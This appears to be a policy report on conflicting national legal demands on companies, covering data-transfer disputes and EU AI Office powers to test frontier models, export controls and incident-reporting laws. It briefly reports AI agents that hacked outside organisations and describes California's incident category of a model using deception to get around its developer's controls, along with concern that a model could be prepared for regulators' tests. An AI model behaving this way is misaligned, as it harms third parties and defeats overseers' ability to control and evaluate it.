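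Meta, Facebook's parent company, kept transferring the data under the clauses with additional measures, as SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission announces £1.2 billion fine* (2023) describes. In 2022 it warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it lost the use of the clauses too, but it never did. In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of its 2022 revenue, and ordered it to suspend future transfers within five months.

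Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not want to fine Meta because it thought suspending the data transfers was enough. Its *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* reports that four of the 47 other supervisory authorities objected to its draft decision, and all four wanted a fine. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes among the authorities, overruled the Irish regulator. Meta then avoided the suspension. On 10 July, three months before the deadline, the European Commission adopted the third framework, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023) credits the framework with easing Meta's obligation.

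The new framework rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 to strengthen privacy safeguards in signals intelligence. A companion regulation created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints (eucrim, *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, and lost in September 2025. The court found that the United States ensured adequate protection on the date of the Commission's 2023 decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Arrêt du Tribunal dans l'affaire T-553/23*, press release, 2025), but much has changed in Washington since then.

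Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). Two concern the review court. He considers its judges too exposed to the executive and objects that no act of Congress established it. In the others, he challenges bulk collection without prior approval from an independent body, and the president's power to expand the permitted purposes in secret. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

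On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling added a problem for the framework because the FTC enforces the companies' promises under it. The European Commission's decision relies on the agency 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb, which Schrems chairs, concludes that the whole structure has collapsed. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials disagree with that conclusion. A European Commission official said that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework and did not change the limits on government access, while her American counterpart saw no practical effect on enforcement.

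The officials are right that the framework remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. More than 3,700 organisations were still using it in November. noyb's point about the review court seems harder to answer, because a president created that court by executive action and a later president can change it the same way. Schrems said in August that a new challenge was in preparation.

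Two gaps separated the three frameworks, one from October 2015 to July 2016 and the other from July 2020 to July 2023, about three years and nine months in total. Companies kept transferring data during both gaps, at their own legal risk, while governments negotiated. Regulators later fined a few of them. In 2024, for instance, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for transfers during the second gap.

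### Bank messages in Virginia

SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between banks. Until the end of 2009 it kept every message for 124 days at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing large blocks of messages from the Virginia centre and searching them for people with suspected links to terrorism. European data-protection law restricted such transfers, but the American subpoenas, backed by penalties, were the more immediate threat. SWIFT complied in secret, though it obtained some limits, including the right for its own staff to watch the searches and stop any that seemed improper.

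*The New York Times* revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. That September the Belgian privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, though it acknowledged that the company was caught between two legal systems. It did not fine SWIFT, and closed its file in 2008.

By then SWIFT was building a new centre in Switzerland. From January 2010, messages between European banks no longer passed through Virginia, and the Treasury needed European consent to keep receiving them. EU governments had signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. On 11 February 2010, the Parliament rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to bulk data transfers and weak redress for Europeans, and many resented the timing.

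The Parliament approved a revised agreement in July by 484 votes to 109, and it took effect on 1 August. Europol, the EU's police agency, now had to check every American request before SWIFT answered it. An EU-appointed official would monitor searches inside the Treasury, which still received messages in bulk.

The new safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011 Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too abstract to check properly and that Europol had approved them all. After reports in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had tapped SWIFT's network anyway, the Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the Commission kept it in force.

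### Apple's encrypted backups

The British dispute with Apple most resembles a dispute over an AI model, of the four, because the government wanted to change what a product could do. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups and most other iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data. A British technical capability notice can require a company to keep the ability to remove encryption that it has applied. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice does not itself authorise surveillance, since the police or intelligence agencies still need a warrant for the data. The company may not disclose that it has received a notice.

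Press reports in February 2025 described a notice served on Apple in January that covered encrypted material from users worldwide. Later in February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users. One of the reports, quoted in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), pointed out that the withdrawal would not satisfy a demand for access to the service in other countries. Apple also challenged the notice before the tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance powers. The company said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" in a statement carried by Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*.

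American law probably did not forbid Apple to obey. The US–UK agreement under the CLOUD Act bars British orders that target Americans' data, but a capability notice is not a request for any particular person's data. The US government was the main opponent of the notice, which it treated as an intrusion on Americans' privacy. In August 2025 it announced that Britain had backed down, which British officials neither confirmed nor denied. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had sent Apple a second notice in September. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, one of the campaign groups that brought a parallel claim, describes the second notice as aimed only at British users. Two British sources told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing for withdrawal.

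The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had argued that even confirming this would harm national security, but they produced no assessment of any harm from the disclosures the tribunal had allowed in April 2025, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a report by the community news site anoni.net, states that the judges also inferred that the government had authorised briefings to newspapers. However, the judges agreed to keep the notice's contents secret.

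Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and part of it will probably take place without Apple. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) records that the September hearing included a closed session without the company, and that a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for Apple's interests. Meanwhile, new British users cannot turn the feature on, and existing users have no deadline for turning it off. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government as saying that Apple must simply "maintain the ability" to help investigators.

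The secrecy rule could itself create a true conflict. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress. If a congressional committee subpoenaed Apple, the company would have to either break British secrecy law or defy the subpoena.

### The outcomes side by side

The durations below run from the first order, complaint or public report to the event that closed the dispute, or to December 2026 for disputes still open.

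| Dispute | Opposed duties | What the company did | Duration | What ended it | What stayed unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Irish server | US warrant for emails; European limits on transfer, never shown to forbid it | Refused and litigated | 4 years 4 months (December 2013 to April 2018) | A new US statute | US warrants for data in the EU, where no executive agreement applies |
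| EU–US transfers | EU duty to ensure equivalent protection; US duty to give intelligence agencies access | Meta kept transferring data and took the fine | 13 years 5 months so far (since June 2013) | Nothing yet; three frameworks gave temporary relief | Latombe's appeal, and the effect of *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| SWIFT bank messages | US subpoenas; Belgian and EU data-protection law | Complied in secret, then moved European data | 4 years 1 month from exposure (June 2006 to August 2010); almost 9 years from the first subpoenas | An EU–US agreement | Bulk transfer and the quality of Europol's checks |
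| Apple's encrypted backups | UK notice to keep access; US government opposition, but no clear US ban | Withdrew the feature in Britain and litigated | 1 year 11 months so far (since January 2025) | Nothing yet; a narrower notice reduced US opposition | Whether the notice is lawful, and what it requires |

The SWIFT case is the best evidence that the power to enforce matters. The company, the messages and the Treasury's purpose stayed the same, but once the European messages were no longer stored in Virginia, the Treasury had to negotiate for what it had previously subpoenaed. The Parliament gained its veto at almost the same time, which complicates the comparison, but the veto would have meant little if the Treasury could still have subpoenaed the same messages in Virginia. The case also shows that a company's nationality may matter less than where its servers and staff are, since SWIFT,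 a Belgian cooperative, had complied with US subpoenas for years.

A dispute is easier to contain when the company can separate its service by country. Apple could turn off one feature for British users and leave it on elsewhere, and US pressure eased once Britain's notice reportedly covered only those users. SWIFT could route European messages through Switzerland. Meta had a harder task because a German user's photograph may appear in an American's feed. Separation does not always satisfy the government making the demand. Britain's earlier notice, for example, applied worldwide.

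In all four disputes, the government that wanted access kept most of it. American prosecutors can now obtain emails stored abroad, the Treasury still receives bank messages, and US intelligence agencies still collect Europeans' communications, with more safeguards than in 2013. Britain has kept its notice in some form. National security was at issue in every dispute except Microsoft's, where the outcome was similar, so a security claim does not explain who won. The clearest effect of the security claims was secrecy. SWIFT's users knew nothing of the subpoenas for almost five years, and Apple cannot hear all the evidence in its own case.

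The governments also needed one another. European police used leads from the Treasury's programme, Britain wanted quick access to American providers, and both sides of the Atlantic depended on the trade that data transfers support. These needs gave governments reasons to settle that courts could not supply. In each case judges changed the parties' bargaining positions, but only governments or legislatures could produce a lasting rule or even a temporary settlement. Bargaining can take longer where states trust each other less, as the US–China dispute over audit papers suggests.

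### How far an AI model resembles a mailbox

Personal data concerns a particular person. Schrems could bring a case because the data was his, and a prosecutor could ask Microsoft for just one customer's emails. Model weights cannot be divided by user, because the same weights serve people in Berlin and Boston, and a regulator with a full copy has the entire product. No European citizen has an obvious personal right to make a developer show the weights to the AI Office, so a dispute over them would probably lack the private litigants who kept the transfer cases going.

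The possible harm is different too. A wrongly disclosed email injures the people it concerns, while stolen weights could permanently give an attacker the model's most dangerous abilities. A government that refuses to let weights leave the country therefore has a more serious reason than those behind many secrecy laws. The analogy to the older cases holds better for a supervised test through an API than for a transfer of weights, because the developer can limit API access to one agency and a few uses.

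In three of the four disputes, the United States wanted data and Europe tried to limit its access. In a conflict over a frontier model, the EU is more likely to seek access and the United States to restrict it. The government that wanted access did well in all these cases, but in most of them it also had direct power over the company or its servers. If that power explains the results, the United States would again have the advantage in a dispute about an American developer, even though it would be the one refusing access.

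Few countries host frontier developers, which weakens the pressure to compromise. Europe could bargain over American access to bank messages because SWIFT was a European company and had moved the data out of America's reach. Europe has no such control over model weights stored in Texas, although it can threaten to restrict access to its market. It may also have bargaining power outside AI, such as over the Dutch machines that chipmakers need to make the most advanced processors, but a deal across several industries would be harder to reach than one about a single database.

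AI models can also be retired faster than courts resolve disputes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and retired it from ChatGPT in April 2025, about 25 months later. Microsoft's dispute lasted 52 months, roughly twice as long. If a court took four years to decide whether a regulator could examine a model, people might have stopped using it by the time the court ruled. The underlying question would remain, just as the transfer dispute continued after two frameworks failed, but the delay would favour whichever side benefited from keeping the model closed.

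### What four cases can support

A developer cannot use these disputes to estimate how often conflicts end in a settlement or how long they last. The disputes are well known partly because they were long and bitter, so a sample of famous cases will leave out those that companies resolved quickly and informally. It will also leave out companies that complied in secret, and SWIFT would be missing too if no newspaper had exposed the Treasury's programme.

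Four cases would be too few to generalize from even without that bias. None of the four companies left a major market, but if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of withdrawal could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level, because four companies in a row would all stay about one time in twenty at that rate (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The durations are also too few and too varied to predict how long a new dispute would last. Both completed disputes took a little over four years, but the transfer dispute has already lasted more than three times as long. All four disputes involve allies, so they are a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China.

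The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a useful test of the lessons from the four cases, which did not include it. Those cases would have suggested that Anthropic would obey the government able to enforce against it, and that diplomacy would matter more than litigation. Both expectations fit what happened. But the cases gave no reason to expect that the restrictions would be gone within the month. Anthropic also did not separate its users as Apple had done. It disabled the models for everyone, perhaps because an order based on nationality is harder to apply than one based on location.

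Forecasts based on these cases should therefore be conditional and mostly qualitative. Suppose that EU law required an American developer to let the AI Office test a model and a US order forbade it. The developer would probably obey the US order while it sought a licence and offered the EU something narrower, such as written test results. An arrangement between the governments would be more likely than a court ruling to settle the conflict, but this is less certain than in the older disputes because the United States would have less to gain from an arrangement. The cases give almost no basis for predicting when the conflict would be settled.

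## Giving foreign regulators access to test a model

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the European Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model and require changes to it. The AI Office does most of this work. American developers also let their own government test their models, but only by agreement. A true conflict would arise if the Commission formally demanded access that a developer's home government had forbidden. The nearest case so far is the EU's 2026 effort to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

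### What the AI Office can demand

The process normally starts with documents. *Article 91* (European Commission's online text) allows the Commission to request the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Before sending it, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in effect an organised round of questions.

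If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows it to evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Here too, a structured dialogue may come first, giving the developer a chance to propose a form of testing that its home government permits.

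Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may then ask the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, which often end with a company's promise and no finding that it broke the law.

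Article 92 does not define "other technical means", but rules adopted on 20 July do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists internal access, source code, model weights, the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Testers may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and possibly more. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can therefore ask for a copy of the weights, but the access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission would presumably have to explain why an API was not enough.

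The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, because a provider that could read the tests could prepare the model for them. But an American export licence might require the provider to record who used the model and for what. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, which leaves room for a compromise, such as having an independent party keep the log.

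The regulation has no exception for a provider whose own government forbids access. The closest provision requires the Commission to consider all relevant facts and law when it sets a deadline, and lets it extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons. A developer waiting for an American licence could ask for a few more weeks, but it would still have to give access. If the Commission sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

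### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he considers misleading. The AI Office expected providers to have already determined whether their models were general-purpose or carried systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

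Christoph wrote in May that the AI Office could either send routine requests early or wait for something to go wrong. It seems to have sent requests early, although incidents had also occurred by then. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Such an investigation could lead to a request for access to the models involved, including any unreleased ones.

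The AI Office may struggle to use that access well. It had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office will probably rely on outsiders for demanding tests. These outsiders must have adequate security, and the Commission has to consider whether they have worked for any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so that condition could further reduce an already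 small pool of testers.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", the first outside organisations to use them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models the order covers. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that agencies must accept.

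The order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. TechTarget questions how voluntary the review will be for companies that want federal contracts. The order also has the government help developers choose their trusted partners, which gives Washington an informal say over whether a foreign agency sees a new model early.

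The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. When the three companies signed, CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

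None of this conflicts with the AI Act. A developer can let CAISI test a model before the AI Office does, and no EU law requires the developer to launch in Europe by a particular date. An American company can let American officials test an unguarded model without exporting anything, whereas the same test by EU officials could need an export licence.

### The EU's request for Mythos

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, and had Mythos 5.1 by early September. Press accounts often call all three "Mythos", which makes it hard to tell which versions the EU was offered and which it received.

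European officials wanted access to Mythos Preview because it could find serious software flaws. In its first month it found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities previously unknown to software makers, including some in programs used by European banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic shared the model only with selected organisations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it, but no EU institution had access.

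In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Its rival OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could also find and exploit software flaws, IAPP reported. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU. The Commission kept pressing Anthropic, and a Commission spokesman said that after August it would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

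Commission officials travelled to San Francisco on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that any final decision on EU access would probably need approval, and the US export order in June showed that Washington could withhold it. A few days after the visit, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The offer must have been for Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was not yet out. According to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

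It is unclear whether ENISA ever used Mythos Preview. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, listed the agency among the model's users on 17 June, but this may only reflect the offer of access. On 10 September the Commission's spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had by then been using Mythos 5 for three months. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised Mythos 5 three months earlier, but it probably confuses this with the offer of Mythos Preview. It also reports that ENISA did not yet have access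 to Mythos 5.1.

The Commission's powers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, since they had been in force for more than five weeks when ENISA got access. But the spokesman credited "constructive engagement", which suggests a voluntary arrangement, and ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The end of the US restrictions on 30 June was probably at least as important as the Commission's powers, because Anthropic could not have given access to Mythos 5 before then, whatever the EU threatened.

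Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models within the Act's scope. For those models, it contradicts The Next Web's claim in June that the Act could not compel an American company to share its strongest model with European regulators. But many of the Europeans demanding Mythos wanted to use it to find flaws in their own banks and networks, which the Act gives them no right to do.

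A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it for the next release. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's release.

### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The closest precedent for a conflict over inspections is the dispute between the United States and China over auditors' papers. Since 2002, US law has required firms that audit companies listed in the United States to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The inspectors read the working papers in which auditors record how they checked a company's accounts. China required its audit firms to keep those papers in the country and not to give them to foreign regulators without permission.

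In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed Deloitte's Shanghai firm for its papers on Longtop, a software company suspected of fraud. The firm refused, arguing that its partners could go to prison if it complied. The SEC then brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of all four big accounting networks. In January 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension, but the firms appealed and it never took effect. They settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. By then Chinese regulators had begun passing some papers to the SEC, but regular inspections were still impossible.

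Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020, after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed earlier that year that employees had fabricated sales. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

The two governments signed an inspection agreement in August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete audit papers and interview staff. Chinese regulators would pass on the papers and take part in the interviews, and inspectors could view some sensitive information but not copy it. The inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had received full access. It later reported serious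 deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined, so the inspections were evidently more than a formality.

The threat to delist the auditors' clients achieved much more than a decade of legal action against the auditors themselves. It worked because it had a timetable and Beijing wanted its companies to keep access to American investors. The agreement also protected what each side cared about, since American inspectors saw the papers and Chinese officials stayed involved in the process.

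The EU can similarly threaten to exclude a model from its market, but carrying out that threat would be more painful. American investors can buy other shares if a Chinese company leaves the New York Stock Exchange, but European businesses may depend on a model with no equal. Like the older data disputes, the Hong Kong arrangement is a better guide to supervised testing than to any transfer of weights.

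### What each form of access reveals

The table compares four ways of testing a model. The last column covers American and Chinese rules because most frontier developers are based in those two countries.

| Form of access | What testers can learn | What could leak | Export or secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| API from the regulator's office | How the model answers, and what it can do if the developer removes its safeguards | Dangerous outputs, such as a working cyberattack | US law has usually treated remote use as a service, but a special order can restrict it; Chinese data bans matter little if the servers and logs are outside China |
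| Testing at the developer's site | Internal reasoning, tools, security, and how the model behaves after further training | Technical know-how that testers remember | Showing controlled technology to a foreign tester can be a deemed export; in China, foreign officials would need permission to investigate |
| Secure room for code and documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and whether its records support its claims | Trade secrets that readers remember or note down | Letting a foreign person read controlled source code can count as an export; Chinese disclosure bans cover records stored in China |
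| Transfer of weights | Almost anything about the model's behaviour, without the developer watching | The whole model, permanently | A direct export, for which either government could require a licence |

API access is the easiest to permit, but testers may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. OpenAI had this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. According to Martino Lena, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it had been willing. The AI Office could avoid that assumption by testing a version without safeguards, as CAISI can. Such a version is more dangerous if the wrong people get access to it, so the developer would have good reason to insist on a secure connection and a short list of users.

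On-site testing can show things that testing through an API cannot, such as whether a thief could copy the weights or whether the model behaves differently after more training. It also keeps the model on the developer's own machines. The legal difficulty is the testers' citizenship. If the AI Office sent a French expert and an Iranian expert to California and the developer showed them controlled technology, US law could treat the visit as an export to both France and Iran. The Commission might get a licence for the French expert but not the Iranian one. It would then have to let the US government influence its choice of experts or try another form of testing.

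A secure room suits source code and training records, but it does not avoid export law, because reading controlled source code can count as receiving it. For Chinese records, a room in Shanghai would keep the originals in China, though a foreign regulator would still need official permission to read them there. Chinese officials might find that easier to approve than sending the records abroad, as they did with the audit papers.

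A copy of the weights would let the AI Office test a model for as long as it liked without revealing its methods to the developer. But the Office would have to protect the weights from foreign intelligence agencies, which would badly want them, and pay for the computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory would take at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. On-site testing would reveal nearly as much about most questions the Office is likely to ask, at far lower risk.

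More access will not settle every question about safety. Martino Lena argues that developers make choices, such as how to count a refusal or when to stop testing, that look technical but depend partly on values. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of these choices and require developers to explain each one. Requiring explanations would also be easier to reconcile with export controls than broader access, because a developer can often justify a choice without revealing how to build the model.

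### When a Chinese developer's records cannot leave China

Suppose a Beijing company sells API access in Europe to a model with systemic risk, using servers in Frankfurt. The AI Office asks the company's EU representative for reports on the model's cyber abilities and for records of how the company trained it. Both are stored in Beijing, and the company replies that Chinese law bars it from handing them over.

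The AI Office should first ask the company which prohibition it means. The Data Security Law bans unapproved disclosure to foreign courts and law enforcement. It is debatable whether that ban covers the AI Office, which is an administrative regulator, but a cautious company would assume that it does. If China's justice ministry had issued a specific order against the investigation, as it did in the Nuctech case, there would be little doubt that a prohibition applied.

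The company could then supply whatever it already keeps in Europe and apply in Beijing for permission to send the rest. If it had applied promptly, it would have a reasonable case for a longer deadline, but a weaker one for refusing altogether. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend a Commission demand for Nuctech emails held on servers in China, although Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented disclosure. The ruling was only interim, but it suggests that European courts, like American ones, will not readily accept a foreign ban as an excuse.

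Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has obtained is insufficient, so a refusal to hand over documents can itself justify a test. Testing the model on the Frankfurt servers, which are in the EU, would not require the company to send any records out of China. If the company had published the weights, the AI Office could download them and test the model without the company's help.

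Testing would show whether the model could plan a cyberattack, but not what data the company had used to train it or whether its Beijing offices were secure. If the missing records concerned those matters, the company might face a true conflict. The Commission would have to decide whether the gap was serious enough to restrict the model in Europe. A restriction might achieve little if the weights were already public. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the weights stayed freely available online.

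### Hungary's plan to put EU experts inside the labs

Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join developers while they are still building and testing models. The experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development, Bede (2026) reports on the Hungarian news site 444. Hungary circulated the proposal in an informal paper in October, and its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted it again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar suggestions, but argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

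Resident experts would learn about problems earlier than a regulator that waits for a finished product. They might also notice what documents leave out, such as a test the company dropped because the results were awkward. But staff who spend months inside a lab can come to share its assumptions, and the EU would need more specialists than the AI Office seems able to spare.

The EU could not impose the plan on an American lab under its current powers. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, but not to halt a training run in Texas, and the Act may not cover unreleased models. New EU legislation might make resident experts a condition of selling in Europe, but their daily work would expose them to unreleased technology, some of which might need an export licence. The US government could block the plan by refusing those licences. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic has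 committed to embedding outside evaluators. An EU expert might become one of them if the US government agreed.

### How a formal demand would probably turn out

The outcome would depend mostly on the kind of access the Commission requested and whether the US government objected. These estimates cover demands made before the end of 2027. They are judgements based on a handful of cases, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual numbers.

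If the Commission demanded API access to an American model already on sale in the EU, and no US order forbade it, the developer would comply perhaps nine times in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic have given ENISA similar access without a formal demand. If the Commission instead demanded a copy of the weights, the developer would probably offer testing on its own machines and go to court if the Commission refused. The chance that it would hand over the weights within a year seems no better than one in twenty.

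If a US order did forbid access, supervised testing within a year might be slightly more likely than not. The June restrictions lasted less than a month, but the audit agreement took 20 months even under a serious threat. A Chinese developer in the same position would be more likely to permit tests on European servers than to send records from China.

Political pressure for access is growing. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the United States accepted such a scheme, supervised access would become much more likely. Without American support, new testing laws elsewhere would make formal demands for access more common and could turn more disagreements into true conflicts.

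## Reporting incidents to several governments

Developers must report serious incidents without waiting for a regulator to ask, often while their engineers are still investigating. One break-in by an AI agent could require reports in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing, and from January 2027 in New York. The laws differ on what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon.

### What each law requires

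Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The voluntary Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

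The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it caused one of the harms the definition does list. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

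California's SB 53 covers fewer events. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
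- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The table adds New York's law, two sets of Chinese rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers flaws in software and connected devices.

| Rule | Who reports what | Recipient | Deadline | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
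| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider: serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Other authorities, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone's life or health is in imminent danger | Governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government, but not the public on request |
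| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer: critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | State officials, on terms close to California's |
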